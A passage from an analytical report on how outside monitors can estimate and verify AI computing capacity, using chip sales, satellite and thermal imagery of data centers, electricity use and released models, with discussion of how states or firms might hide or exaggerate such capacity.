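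A firm can easily look stronger than it is in the press by announcing an enormous order and later cancelling or delaying it. Announcements made in good faith can mislead in the same way. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculated that 400,000 chips should cost about $20 billion, and found that about 100,000 were in place that September. Oracle still did not have all 400,000 in place by April 2026.

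Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware, not when a customer places an order, so an order that is never delivered doesn't affect estimates based on Nvidia's accounts. To fake deliveries on a large scale, a firm would need Nvidia and its auditors to report sales that never happened, and the server makers, TSMC and the memory companies to report matching figures. None of them would gain enough to justify the risk.

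Nvidia's first customer is often a company that assembles servers, and the final owner may receive the machines weeks or months later. Until then, a monitor relying on delivery figures knows that someone has the chips but may be wrong about who will use them.

### Rating the indicator

World production of AI chips and the equipment that makes them is the hardest part of this evidence to hide or fake, because companies in several countries would have to falsify their accounts together. The chips and equipment become harder to trace after each sale.

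| Evidence | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| World output of advanced chips | High | High |
| A country's total chip imports | Moderate for tens of thousands, high for hundreds of thousands | Moderate through false buyers |
| Which organisation owns or rents the chips | Low | Low for an announced order, high for deliveries in a supplier's accounts |
| Chips a country makes for itself | Moderate | Low for an official claim |

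The rating for imports reflects the smuggling evidence. Outsiders learned within a year or two that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents had probably entered China, but they have rarely been able to identify the final users. A state that wants to hide one project can therefore accept others knowing roughly how many chips the country has.

Domestic production rates as moderate because a state that relies on it has to accept fewer and weaker chips. A state without an advanced chip industry would have to import its chips or rent them abroad, and if it rented them, a foreign cloud company would know how much computing it was using.

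## Construction of data centers

Chips missing from trade records still need a building with enough power and cooling to run them. A purpose-built site for tens of thousands of AI chips takes a year or more to finish, and much of the work happens outdoors, where satellites that the owner rarely controls can photograph it.

### From a tip to an address

Epoch AI usually first learns of a data center from company announcements, news outlets, social media posts, other organisations' databases or its own earlier list of chip clusters, rather than from satellite images. That earlier list already included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example. When a lead gives only a county, staff search satellite images of that county, as they did for Amazon's sites in Mississippi. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for a document with a more precise address.

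Permits give details that photographs can't. An air quality permit lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. But permits describe plans, which builders can change. Images showed, for example, that in January 2025 Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

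### Three features seen from above

From above, a data hall is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features that modern AI data centers usually have together:

- **Outdoor cooling units.** These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel machines in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
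- **A substation.** In the United States this usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a rectangular building, but cables still come out.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building the size of a data center is probably a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around it.

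Hospitals have generators and cooling units, and many factories have a substation, so none of these features alone identifies a data center. Suppose that each appears at 90% of data centers, while 10% of other large buildings have similar cooling units, 10% have rows of generators and 20% have a substation. If the features were independent, all three would appear at 73% of data centers and 0.2% of other buildings, a likelihood ratio of about 365. Seeing all three would then raise the estimated probability that a building is a data center from 1% to 79%. But a chip factory that runs day and night may also need all three. If 1% of other large buildings have all three, the ratio falls to 73 and the estimate rises only to 42%. A monitor therefore still needs a permit, a company statement or a close resemblance to a known site.

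How much an analyst can see depends on the resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| Resolution | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Sentinel-2, free | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs |
| 3.5 metres, infrared | HotSat-2, commercial | Probably the heat of buildings and cooling equipment |
| 50 centimetres | Commercial satellites | Data halls, generators, substations, cooling towers |
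| 30 centimetres or finer | Commercial satellites | The number of fans on each cooling unit, which analysts use to estimate power |

### A year or more in the open

The Federation of American Scientists says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, citing the data firm Sightline Climate. The longer figure probably includes planning, when there is nothing to photograph.

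Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install the cooling equipment and substations. Even if clouds spoil all but one satellite image a month, a monitor gets a dozen usable images during a 12-month build. Images taken before the roof goes on can show more than later ones, because the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Satellite companies keep their old images, so a monitor who hears of a site after it opens may still be able to see how it was built.

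### How much of the world's compute monitors have located

Epoch AI's database is the best public test of the method. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% range of 30 to 78%. The range is wide because the compute at the listed sites and the world total are both estimates. The database now lists 96 sites totaling 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

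The share tripled while the world's stock of AI compute was also growing fast, so the amount located more than tripled. Some of the increase is at sites that opened during the year, and some is at sites that Epoch AI had not previously looked for.

The missing 55% is not evidence of hiding, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, applies a lower size threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says that many sites under 100 MW are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases but could add up to a lot of compute.

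Chip accounting supports the innocent explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's leading AI chips to an owner when it had located 15% of them. So more than 60% of the chips belonged to identified companies but were in buildings that the database did not yet list.

Other analysts track sites that Epoch AI leaves out. SemiAnalysis has tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities run by over 60 operators, with over 24 GW of total capacity, according to *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網. The total covers data centers in general, not just those for AI.

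Because Epoch AI's database is incomplete, finding no entry for a site is weaker evidence that the site does not exist. If a monitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a firm has an undisclosed AI site, and the database would list such a site 45% of the time, finding no entry lowers the estimate to 12%. If the firm is hiding the site and the database would list it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 18%. The chance of being listed is higher than 45% for very large sites, because that figure is a share of compute and Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first.

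### Checking a company's claims at Ajman

Satellite images are most useful when someone has already described what is supposed to be at a site. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

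The first claim, Khazna's announcement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it, and an image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show workers still adding layers to the base. The steel was not nearly complete until around 22 August, when part of the foundation at the eastern end was still bare. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images contradict the claim in its ordinary sense.

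The opening date also slipped. Khazna first promised a working site within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025. The April 2025 statement gave December 2026 for an "initial project phase", a schedule much closer to normal build times.

Larger projects have had the same problem. A 1.4 GW campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April 2026 showed that builders had cleared only six of the ten building plots and started work on one, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax, the firm that analyzed the images, thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the project was on schedule, but later images will show whether they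 were right.

Axios reported in February 2026 that Sightline Climate had found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of the capacity announced for that year. Data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so a site where work had not begun by February would normally open in 2027 or later. SemiAnalysis objected to claims, based on such data, that half of planned American capacity had been cancelled or delayed. It argued that almost all the flagged capacity was speculative, often from developers without financing or equipment orders, and that no careful analyst would have expected it in 2026. This dispute is about how many people believed the announcements, but both analyses imply that announced gigawatts are poor evidence of future compute and that checking sites for construction is an easy and effective way to detect overstatement.

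### What images cannot show

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or the power they use. The federation agrees that ordinary images don't show the chips, but thinks the images are good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

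Chip type can change compute per megawatt even more than it does between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute per megawatt would nearly triple, mostly because of newer chips, which a monitor cannot see from above. In China, domestic chips deliver 10 to 30% as much compute per watt as imported ones, according to Goldman Sachs research cited by 聯合新聞網. Two halls that look identical from above could therefore differ three- to tenfold in compute.

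A monitor can know who owns a data center without knowing who uses it. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's completed data center capacity and rents almost all of the space it uses.

The federation also found that images work better for following known sites than for finding new ones. Large data centers can look too generic to identify without other information about their location, small ones may be in existing buildings, and a finished site changes little from month to month. Epoch AI's success in Mississippi is consistent with this, because it already knew roughly where to look from a newspaper.

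Searching for data centers without a lead would be expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $140 million even at the lowest price. A monitor could use free Sentinel-2 images to narrow the search to cleared land, but China builds so much that a great many construction sites would remain.

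Some data centers also lack one of the three features for ordinary commercial reasons. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Comparison with known Amazon sites can identify these buildings, but it would not help with the first building of someone trying to hide a data center. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, so this gap in detection may narrow.

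### Disguised, underground and underwater sites

A company building a large data center in the United States can hardly keep it secret, because neighbours and permit offices notice. In Memphis, aerial photographs of xAI's gas turbines prompted public complaints. A national government has more ways to hide a site.

The simplest way to hide a data center is to make it look like ordinary industry. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that this has the lowest barrier of three concealment methods, because deliveries and staff movements at an industrial building attract little notice. But the site still has to get rid of heat and draw power. Moving equipment out of sight adds cost, and doing without backup power risks losing work in an outage. The site must also fit its cover story, since a supposed factory with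 a large substation and hardly any trucks would puzzle a careful analyst.

Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the builders still have to dig out and remove rock, and the operators have to release heat. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009, before it began operating. They relied on secret intelligence, so the case shows that governments can find such sites, but not that a monitor using only open sources would have found this one.

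Data centers on the seabed are the least likely of the three. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centers, but its partly submerged site near Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, a tiny fraction of the power that 100,000 H100s need.

For an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Teague and colleagues consider power and cooling manageable and maintenance the main obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. A state could install many spares instead of making repairs, at a high price and with long delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater cluster makes sense only for a wealthy state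 that cares more about secrecy than cost. Outsiders would be most likely to notice it during construction and maintenance, which need specialized shipyards and ships, and would have much more trouble finding it once it was running.

There is little evidence on how well these methods would work, because successful concealment leaves no public case to study. Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment is under-investigated. They think a site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but do not rule out that it could be done.

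### Empty shells and idle centers

Someone who wants to exaggerate their AI capability can build a data center without installing the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. By that estimate, a convincing empty 100 MW site would cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for a fully equipped one. This is much more than a false job advertisement costs, but the owner keeps a usable building.

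Data centers in China show that such buildings can mislead foreigners even when their owners aren't trying to fool them. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* summarizes a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. Developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, but up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle, according to local publications cited in the investigation.

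Local incentives explain much of the waste. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, some companies used AI data centers to qualify for subsidized green energy or land. Some sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit, and others collected loans and tax benefits while their buildings stood unused. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) describes a national program to move computing to western China, where power is cheap. Officials there competed to attract data centers, but the region had too few fast data connections, skilled workers and local customers. Some sites ran at 20 to 30% of capacity, against a target of 60%.

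Goldman Sachs reported in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data center space slowly, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. In November the Russian news agency Prime, relaying the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that industry experts saw both a surplus and a shortage of capacity, with some of it in the wrong places, available at the wrong times or built on the wrong processors. An executive at Tencent said demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

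Counting Chinese data center buildings as working AI capacity in 2025 would have overestimated the country's compute. Ignoring them would be equally wrong, because a finished shell needs only chips to become a working cluster, and satellites would not see the chips being installed.

Heat helps distinguish working sites from idle ones. Payload, a space industry publication, reports that infrared images sold by the London company SatVu could let investors see when a data center starts up, perhaps before its owner announces it. The camera on SatVu's first satellite failed, and the company launched a second satellite in March 2026. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose. Heat shows that a building is using power, but not whether it is training AI models. The site in SatVu's published example was a cryptocurrency mine in Texas.

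### Altered and withheld images

Someone hiding a data center could also tamper with satellite images, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025) notes are fairly easy to alter or even synthesize because their resolution is low and their features are abstract. It raises digital signing as a possible solution, in which the satellite operator would attach a code to each image that anyone could use to check that the file had not changed since.

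A forged satellite image can mislead newspaper readers for a day or two, but is much less useful against a monitor who can order another picture. Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs all sell images, and Sentinel-2 images are public. A forger would have to alter the archives of several companies in different countries and keep doing so as new images came in. If the forger staged the scene instead, every satellite would record the same false site, but the forger would have to pay for an empty shell.

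Monitors may become more vulnerable to deception if they use software to search satellite images for data centers. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats to AI systems that analyze such images and cites studies of camouflage designed to fool them. The danger is small for now because human analysts do the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, automatic detection of data centers is mostly still an idea.

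Price and law also limit access to satellite images. The federation says that a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars and that older ones are easier to get. A government can also restrict what companies under its laws sell. A 1996 US law, for instance, barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those already available from other sources. Such restrictions protect the satellite companies' home countries and their allies. A state that neither hosts the companies nor has influence over their governments can do little about the images they sell. However, a monitor who depended on companies in one country would lack any images that country restricted.

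### Rating the indicator

| Evidence | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a large purpose-built site | Moderate for a state, high for a firm | Moderate, as an empty shell |
| Progress of construction at a known site | High | Low in a press release, high on the ground |
| Computing space inside an existing building | Low | Low |
| Type of chips inside, and who uses them | Low | Low |

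The moderate rating for a state is the least certain. It assumes that the state disguises the site as an industrial facility, accepts some extra cost and delay, and keeps its builders quiet. A state that builds in the open but publishes nothing would avoid that cost, but a monitor with one good lead could then find the site and track construction from the first clearing of land.

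## Electricity use

Working chips draw power and turn nearly all of it into heat, which has to leave the building. Monitors can look for both the power use and the heat to help judge whether a finished data center is running or idle.

### Why the heat must leave

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge, and the energy that moves it becomes heat in the silicon. Unlike an aluminium smelter, which stores some of the energy it uses in the metal it makes, a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. A site drawing 150 MW therefore releases about 150 MW of heat for as long as its chips are busy.

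Cooling equipment only moves this heat elsewhere. Fans blow it into the air, cooling towers carry it off in evaporated water, and a site on a river or the coast can release it into the water instead. Running the chips more slowly reduces the heat, but the work takes longer.

### What outsiders can see and what others report

Monitors can photograph the equipment that brings power to a site and takes heat away. In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked two substations on a satellite image of Colossus, the data center that xAI was building there. One already existed and could supply 8 MW, and the other was planned and would supply 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation of similar size in later images and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That estimate matched the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150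 MW more, and that a substation was being built to supply it.

Estimating a site's electricity use from its substation has limits. Some substations are indoors, especially in hot countries, and cables may run underground. A substation beside a data hall may serve a neighbour, and its size shows only the most it can deliver, which may be far more than the site uses.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
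|---|---|---|
| Power lines and substations | Roughly how much the grid can deliver | How much the site takes |
| Gas turbines on the site | How much power the owner could generate | How hard the turbines are running |
| Cooling units | How much heat the site could remove | How much heat there is |
| Surface heat | Whether equipment was running when the image was taken | What the equipment was doing |
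| Utility and grid statistics | How much electricity customers used | Whether the figures are complete and honest |

A state can withhold or alter the statistics in the last row, but it may not need to do so to hide one site. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 H100s would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours, so a site that size would add less than 0.02% to the national total. It would stand out in the figures for a rural county, or in the utility's unpublished records for that customer. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would refuse.

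### Estimating power from cooling equipment

To turn pictures of cooling equipment into megawatts, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit are good predictors of how much heat the unit can remove. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

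total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power at peak. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for a large cloud company such as Google.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their total cooling capacity under the model is 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. If we assume a cooling overhead of 1.1 for illustration, the IT power would be 210.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW and the building's total power would be 191 × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW.

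Epoch AI checked the cooling figure against a permit for the building. The towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute, according to the permit. An industry rule of thumb equates each 3 gallons a minute with one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat. The towers can therefore remove 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

Most estimates are less accurate than this one. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had another figure for comparison. But it had used those same figures to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate at new sites.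 Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

The error grows when a monitor converts power to compute. If the estimate is 200 MW, the true IT power is probably between 143 and 280 MW. New Carlisle needs 127 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 needs 85 MW. At those rates, the site could hold from about 110,000 to 330,000 H100-equivalents.

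Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI at first took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size because they do not evaporate water. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too high for a building of that size, but a 50% error would have been harder to notice.

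Combining several kinds of evidence gives a better estimate of a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building, including direct reports and its own models of the cooling and chips. The six figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced xAI's Colossus project in June 2024 but said little about its power supply. Residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and the department found none. According to the center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary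 turbines in 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the county's reply.

On 31 March 2025 a photographer working for the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and counted 35 turbines. The center published the images in April and put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a public gas-fired power plant in nearby Brownsville.

Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's facility in South Memphis. Mayor Paul Young responded that, according to xAI, only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center then sent up another flight with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off significant heat, which showed that xAI was using nearly all of them.

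In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. The NAACP said satellite images showed that xAI had by then removed some smaller turbines but added three larger ones. A monitor who counted turbines without noting their size could have thought capacity had fallen. After the notice, xAI removed all the turbines it had not applied to keep, and on 2 July the county issued a permit for 15. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

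The photographs and the threat of a lawsuit probably influenced xAI's decision, but the arrival of more grid power may have too. The utility expected to supply the second 150 MW that autumn, which would have reduced the need for turbines.

A monitor could also easily overestimate a site's power use. In this case, the turbines' 422 MW and the 150 MW from the grid add up to 572 MW, nearly twice the data center's published capacity of 300 MW. Some turbines must have been spare or running below full power, but a thermal image shows only that a turbine is hot.

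### Southaven and the lawsuit

xAI put turbines for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an affiliate had bought a former power plant site. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November 2025, which was the first public sign that turbines were running there. The public can see little of the 114-acre site from the ground, so Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a drone over it in late January 2026. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that several experts analysed the thermal images, which showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November.

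These images had less effect than those from Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines didn't need permits because they were on trailers and therefore mobile, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency said in January that such turbines do need permits. The number of turbines at the site rose from at least 27 in April 2026 to 69 in October.

The NAACP sued xAI over its turbines in April, and the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data center a matter of national security. A federal judge let the department join but refused to dismiss the case (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss it and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules (The Vanguard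 USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). As of early November, she had not ruled on whether xAI broke the law or on the NAACP's request to shut the turbines down.

The state regulator says the ruling does not bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). On 30 November the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The company says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*), and it is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant with a permit for 41 turbines.

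Monitors could follow all this because the United States allows private flights over industrial sites, publishes many official records and lets citizens sue polluters. In a country that closes its airspace, they would have had to rely on satellites.

### Heat seen from orbit

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026), the satellite company SatVu claims that its 3.5-metre images can show when a data center starts up and which substations are under load. SatVu published this after its first satellite's camera failed and before its second satellite launched, so the claim is better read as what the company hoped to sell than as evidence of a working service.

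The Federation of American Scientists, which does not sell thermal images, is more cautious, saying that useful signs of heat from buildings and equipment would likely be visible at this resolution but leaving tests to future research. A truck trailer is narrower than one pixel, so a satellite image might show a warm row at Southaven without enough detail to count the turbines.

The public evidence that thermal images work comes mostly from aircraft and drones, which fly much closer than satellites. According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the Memphis images came from a handheld camera in an airplane, and drone operators often use thermal cameras to inspect industrial facilities.

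Thermal images can also expose a false claim that a site is working. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on 9 March 2026 over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where industry sources listed two 50 MW halls as operational. One hall's rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, and the other hall was still a partly built steel frame. SynMax sells such flights, so it has an interest in finding discrepancies like these, but anyone with a similar camera could have repeated the test.

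A thermal image shows only a single moment. An owner who knew when a satellite would pass could pause the chips beforehand, but doing so for every pass would repeatedly interrupt the work, and drones do not follow a published schedule.

### What power cannot show

Power use does not show whose model is running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 300 MW of power and about 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Elon Musk's company, a direct competitor, had built the site mainly for its own model, Grok. Someone monitoring only the site's power supply, cooling equipment and heat would have had no reason to notice the change. Outsiders learned of it because the companies announced it.

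Electricity use also does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' queries. Anthropic said it wanted Colossus 1 to raise its customers' usage limits, while Musk said Colossus 2 was training the next Grok. Both kinds of work can keep a large site busy around the clock. Training can make power draw rise and fall rapidly, because thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. But detecting this would require a fast meter on the site's supply, which an outside monitor does not have.

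### Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories

Many sites other than data centers draw a high, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration, which has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest draws up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run continuously. A utility can therefore see a 10 MW load, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot conclude from it that the customer is running AI.

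A list of large customers would still be useful because a monitor could rule out most of them. Smelters receive ore and ship metal, and chip factories have hundreds of workers and deliveries of chemicals. If a utility has 40 customers that each draw more than 50 MW around the clock, and the monitor can match 36 to known smelters, mines and factories, only four would need a closer look.

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish from AI data centers because both are buildings full of computers with large cooling systems and few staff. Miners often switch off when electricity becomes expensive, while owners of AI chips, which cost much more, would rather keep them running, so a load that drops at every price spike is more likely to be a mine. Checking for this pattern requires detailed records from the utility. Some mining companies have converted sites to AI, and a converted mine might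 show little change in power use.

A state could hide a data center's electricity use by closing a smelter and giving the data center its power connection. Regional electricity figures would hardly change, but the smelter's output would stop and the data center would need new cooling equipment. A site may look ordinary in power data but unusual in satellite or aerial images, or the reverse, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two.

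### Generating power on site

An owner can avoid the utility altogether by generating electricity at the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. On-site generation is also becoming normal for commercial reasons. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity planned for data centers' own use, enough to power 65% of American homes. A private power plant is therefore weak evidence that the owner wants to hide something.

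Generating power on site makes the heat easier to see. The gas turbines used for this typically turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity and release the rest as hot exhaust. At 35% efficiency, a site using 150 MW would burn about 430 MW of gas. Nearly all of that energy would leave as heat, almost three times as much as if the power had come from the grid.

Turbines leave other traces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their exhaust stacks and air filters are recognisable in satellite images. Turbines are also noisy enough for neighbours to complain, and they need a gas pipeline or frequent fuel deliveries. Their pollution is harder to use as evidence. A study using NASA data, cited in the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that contributes to smog, rose by 3% after xAI began operating in Memphis. A rise that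 small could support other evidence but would be unlikely to lead a monitor to an unknown site.

Buying turbines also involves outsiders. The Vanguard USA mentions a report by Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. A new buyer would have to join the queue at a manufacturer, which would then know about the order. A state that makes its own turbines would avoid this, and one that gave the project the output of an existing dam or nuclear plant would need no new turbines. But less of that plant's power would then reach the grid, and the state would have to hide the drop in its statistics.

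### Wasting power for show

A firm or state that wanted to exaggerate its AI capability could use electric heaters to raise its electricity use. Running 100 MW of heaters for a year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours and cost about $53 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. That is about 1.4% of the $3.8 billion cost of a fully equipped 100 MW data center.

A company faking a data center would also need a grid connection or turbines, and a building with cooling equipment that could plausibly remove the heat. Including $1.2 billion for the shell, the imitation would cost about a third as much as a real data center. The company could earn back some of the power bill by running cryptocurrency machines instead of heaters.

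Faking is much cheaper if the monitor checks only once. At the same assumed price, running the heaters would cost about $144,000 for a day and about $1 million for a week. A firm that already had an empty data center might well pay that to impress investors. A monitor can make faking more expensive by checking repeatedly at unannounced times.

Heaters can raise a site's electricity use, but they don't add to chip sales. If a site appears to draw 500 MW but chip accounting suggests that its owner has chips for only 100 MW, the site may be partly for show, it may hold someone else's chips, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

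### Rating the indicator

| Evidence | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| That a large site is using power | High | Moderate over a year, low for a single day at an existing shell |
| That the power is running AI chips | Moderate | Moderate |
| Utility and grid statistics | Low for a state, high for a firm | Low for a state, high for a firm |
| Whose model is running, and whether it is training | Low | Low |

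The difficulty of hiding power use is rated high for sites of about 100 MW or more because their owners can change how the heat leaves but can't reduce it without giving up computing. The difficulty of hiding what the power is for is rated moderate because a state or firm can pass the site off as another industry, though this causes some delay and the cover story must fit the deliveries and staff. The ratings for faking electricity statistics differ between states and firms because a state can usually control its utilities, while a firm would have to persuade an independent utility to falsify its records.

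## Model releases

Heat and power use show that chips are working, but not what they have produced. Outsiders can learn that by testing a released model, but the developer decides whether they get one and in what form.

### Why a release sets a lower bound

Suppose a laboratory releases a model, and independent testers find that it solves 60% of a set of hard programming problems. If the testers wrote the problems themselves, the model cannot have memorized the answers. Either the laboratory built a model with that ability, or it is passing on answers from someone else's model. Either way, it has access to at least that much capability. It probably had that access some time before the release, because it had to finish the model first.

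If a laboratory's best released model scores 60% on a benchmark, that score is only a lower bound on the laboratory's best capability. The laboratory may have a better model that is still going through safety tests, or one that only its own staff use. A stronger release raises the lower bound. A year without releases leaves it unchanged, and so does a disappointing release, since the earlier model still exists.

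The laboratory may also be uncertain of *C*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models are only ever used by their developer's staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a released system can do at about the time of release, but that nobody outside the companies knows whether they test internal systems as thoroughly as released ones.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

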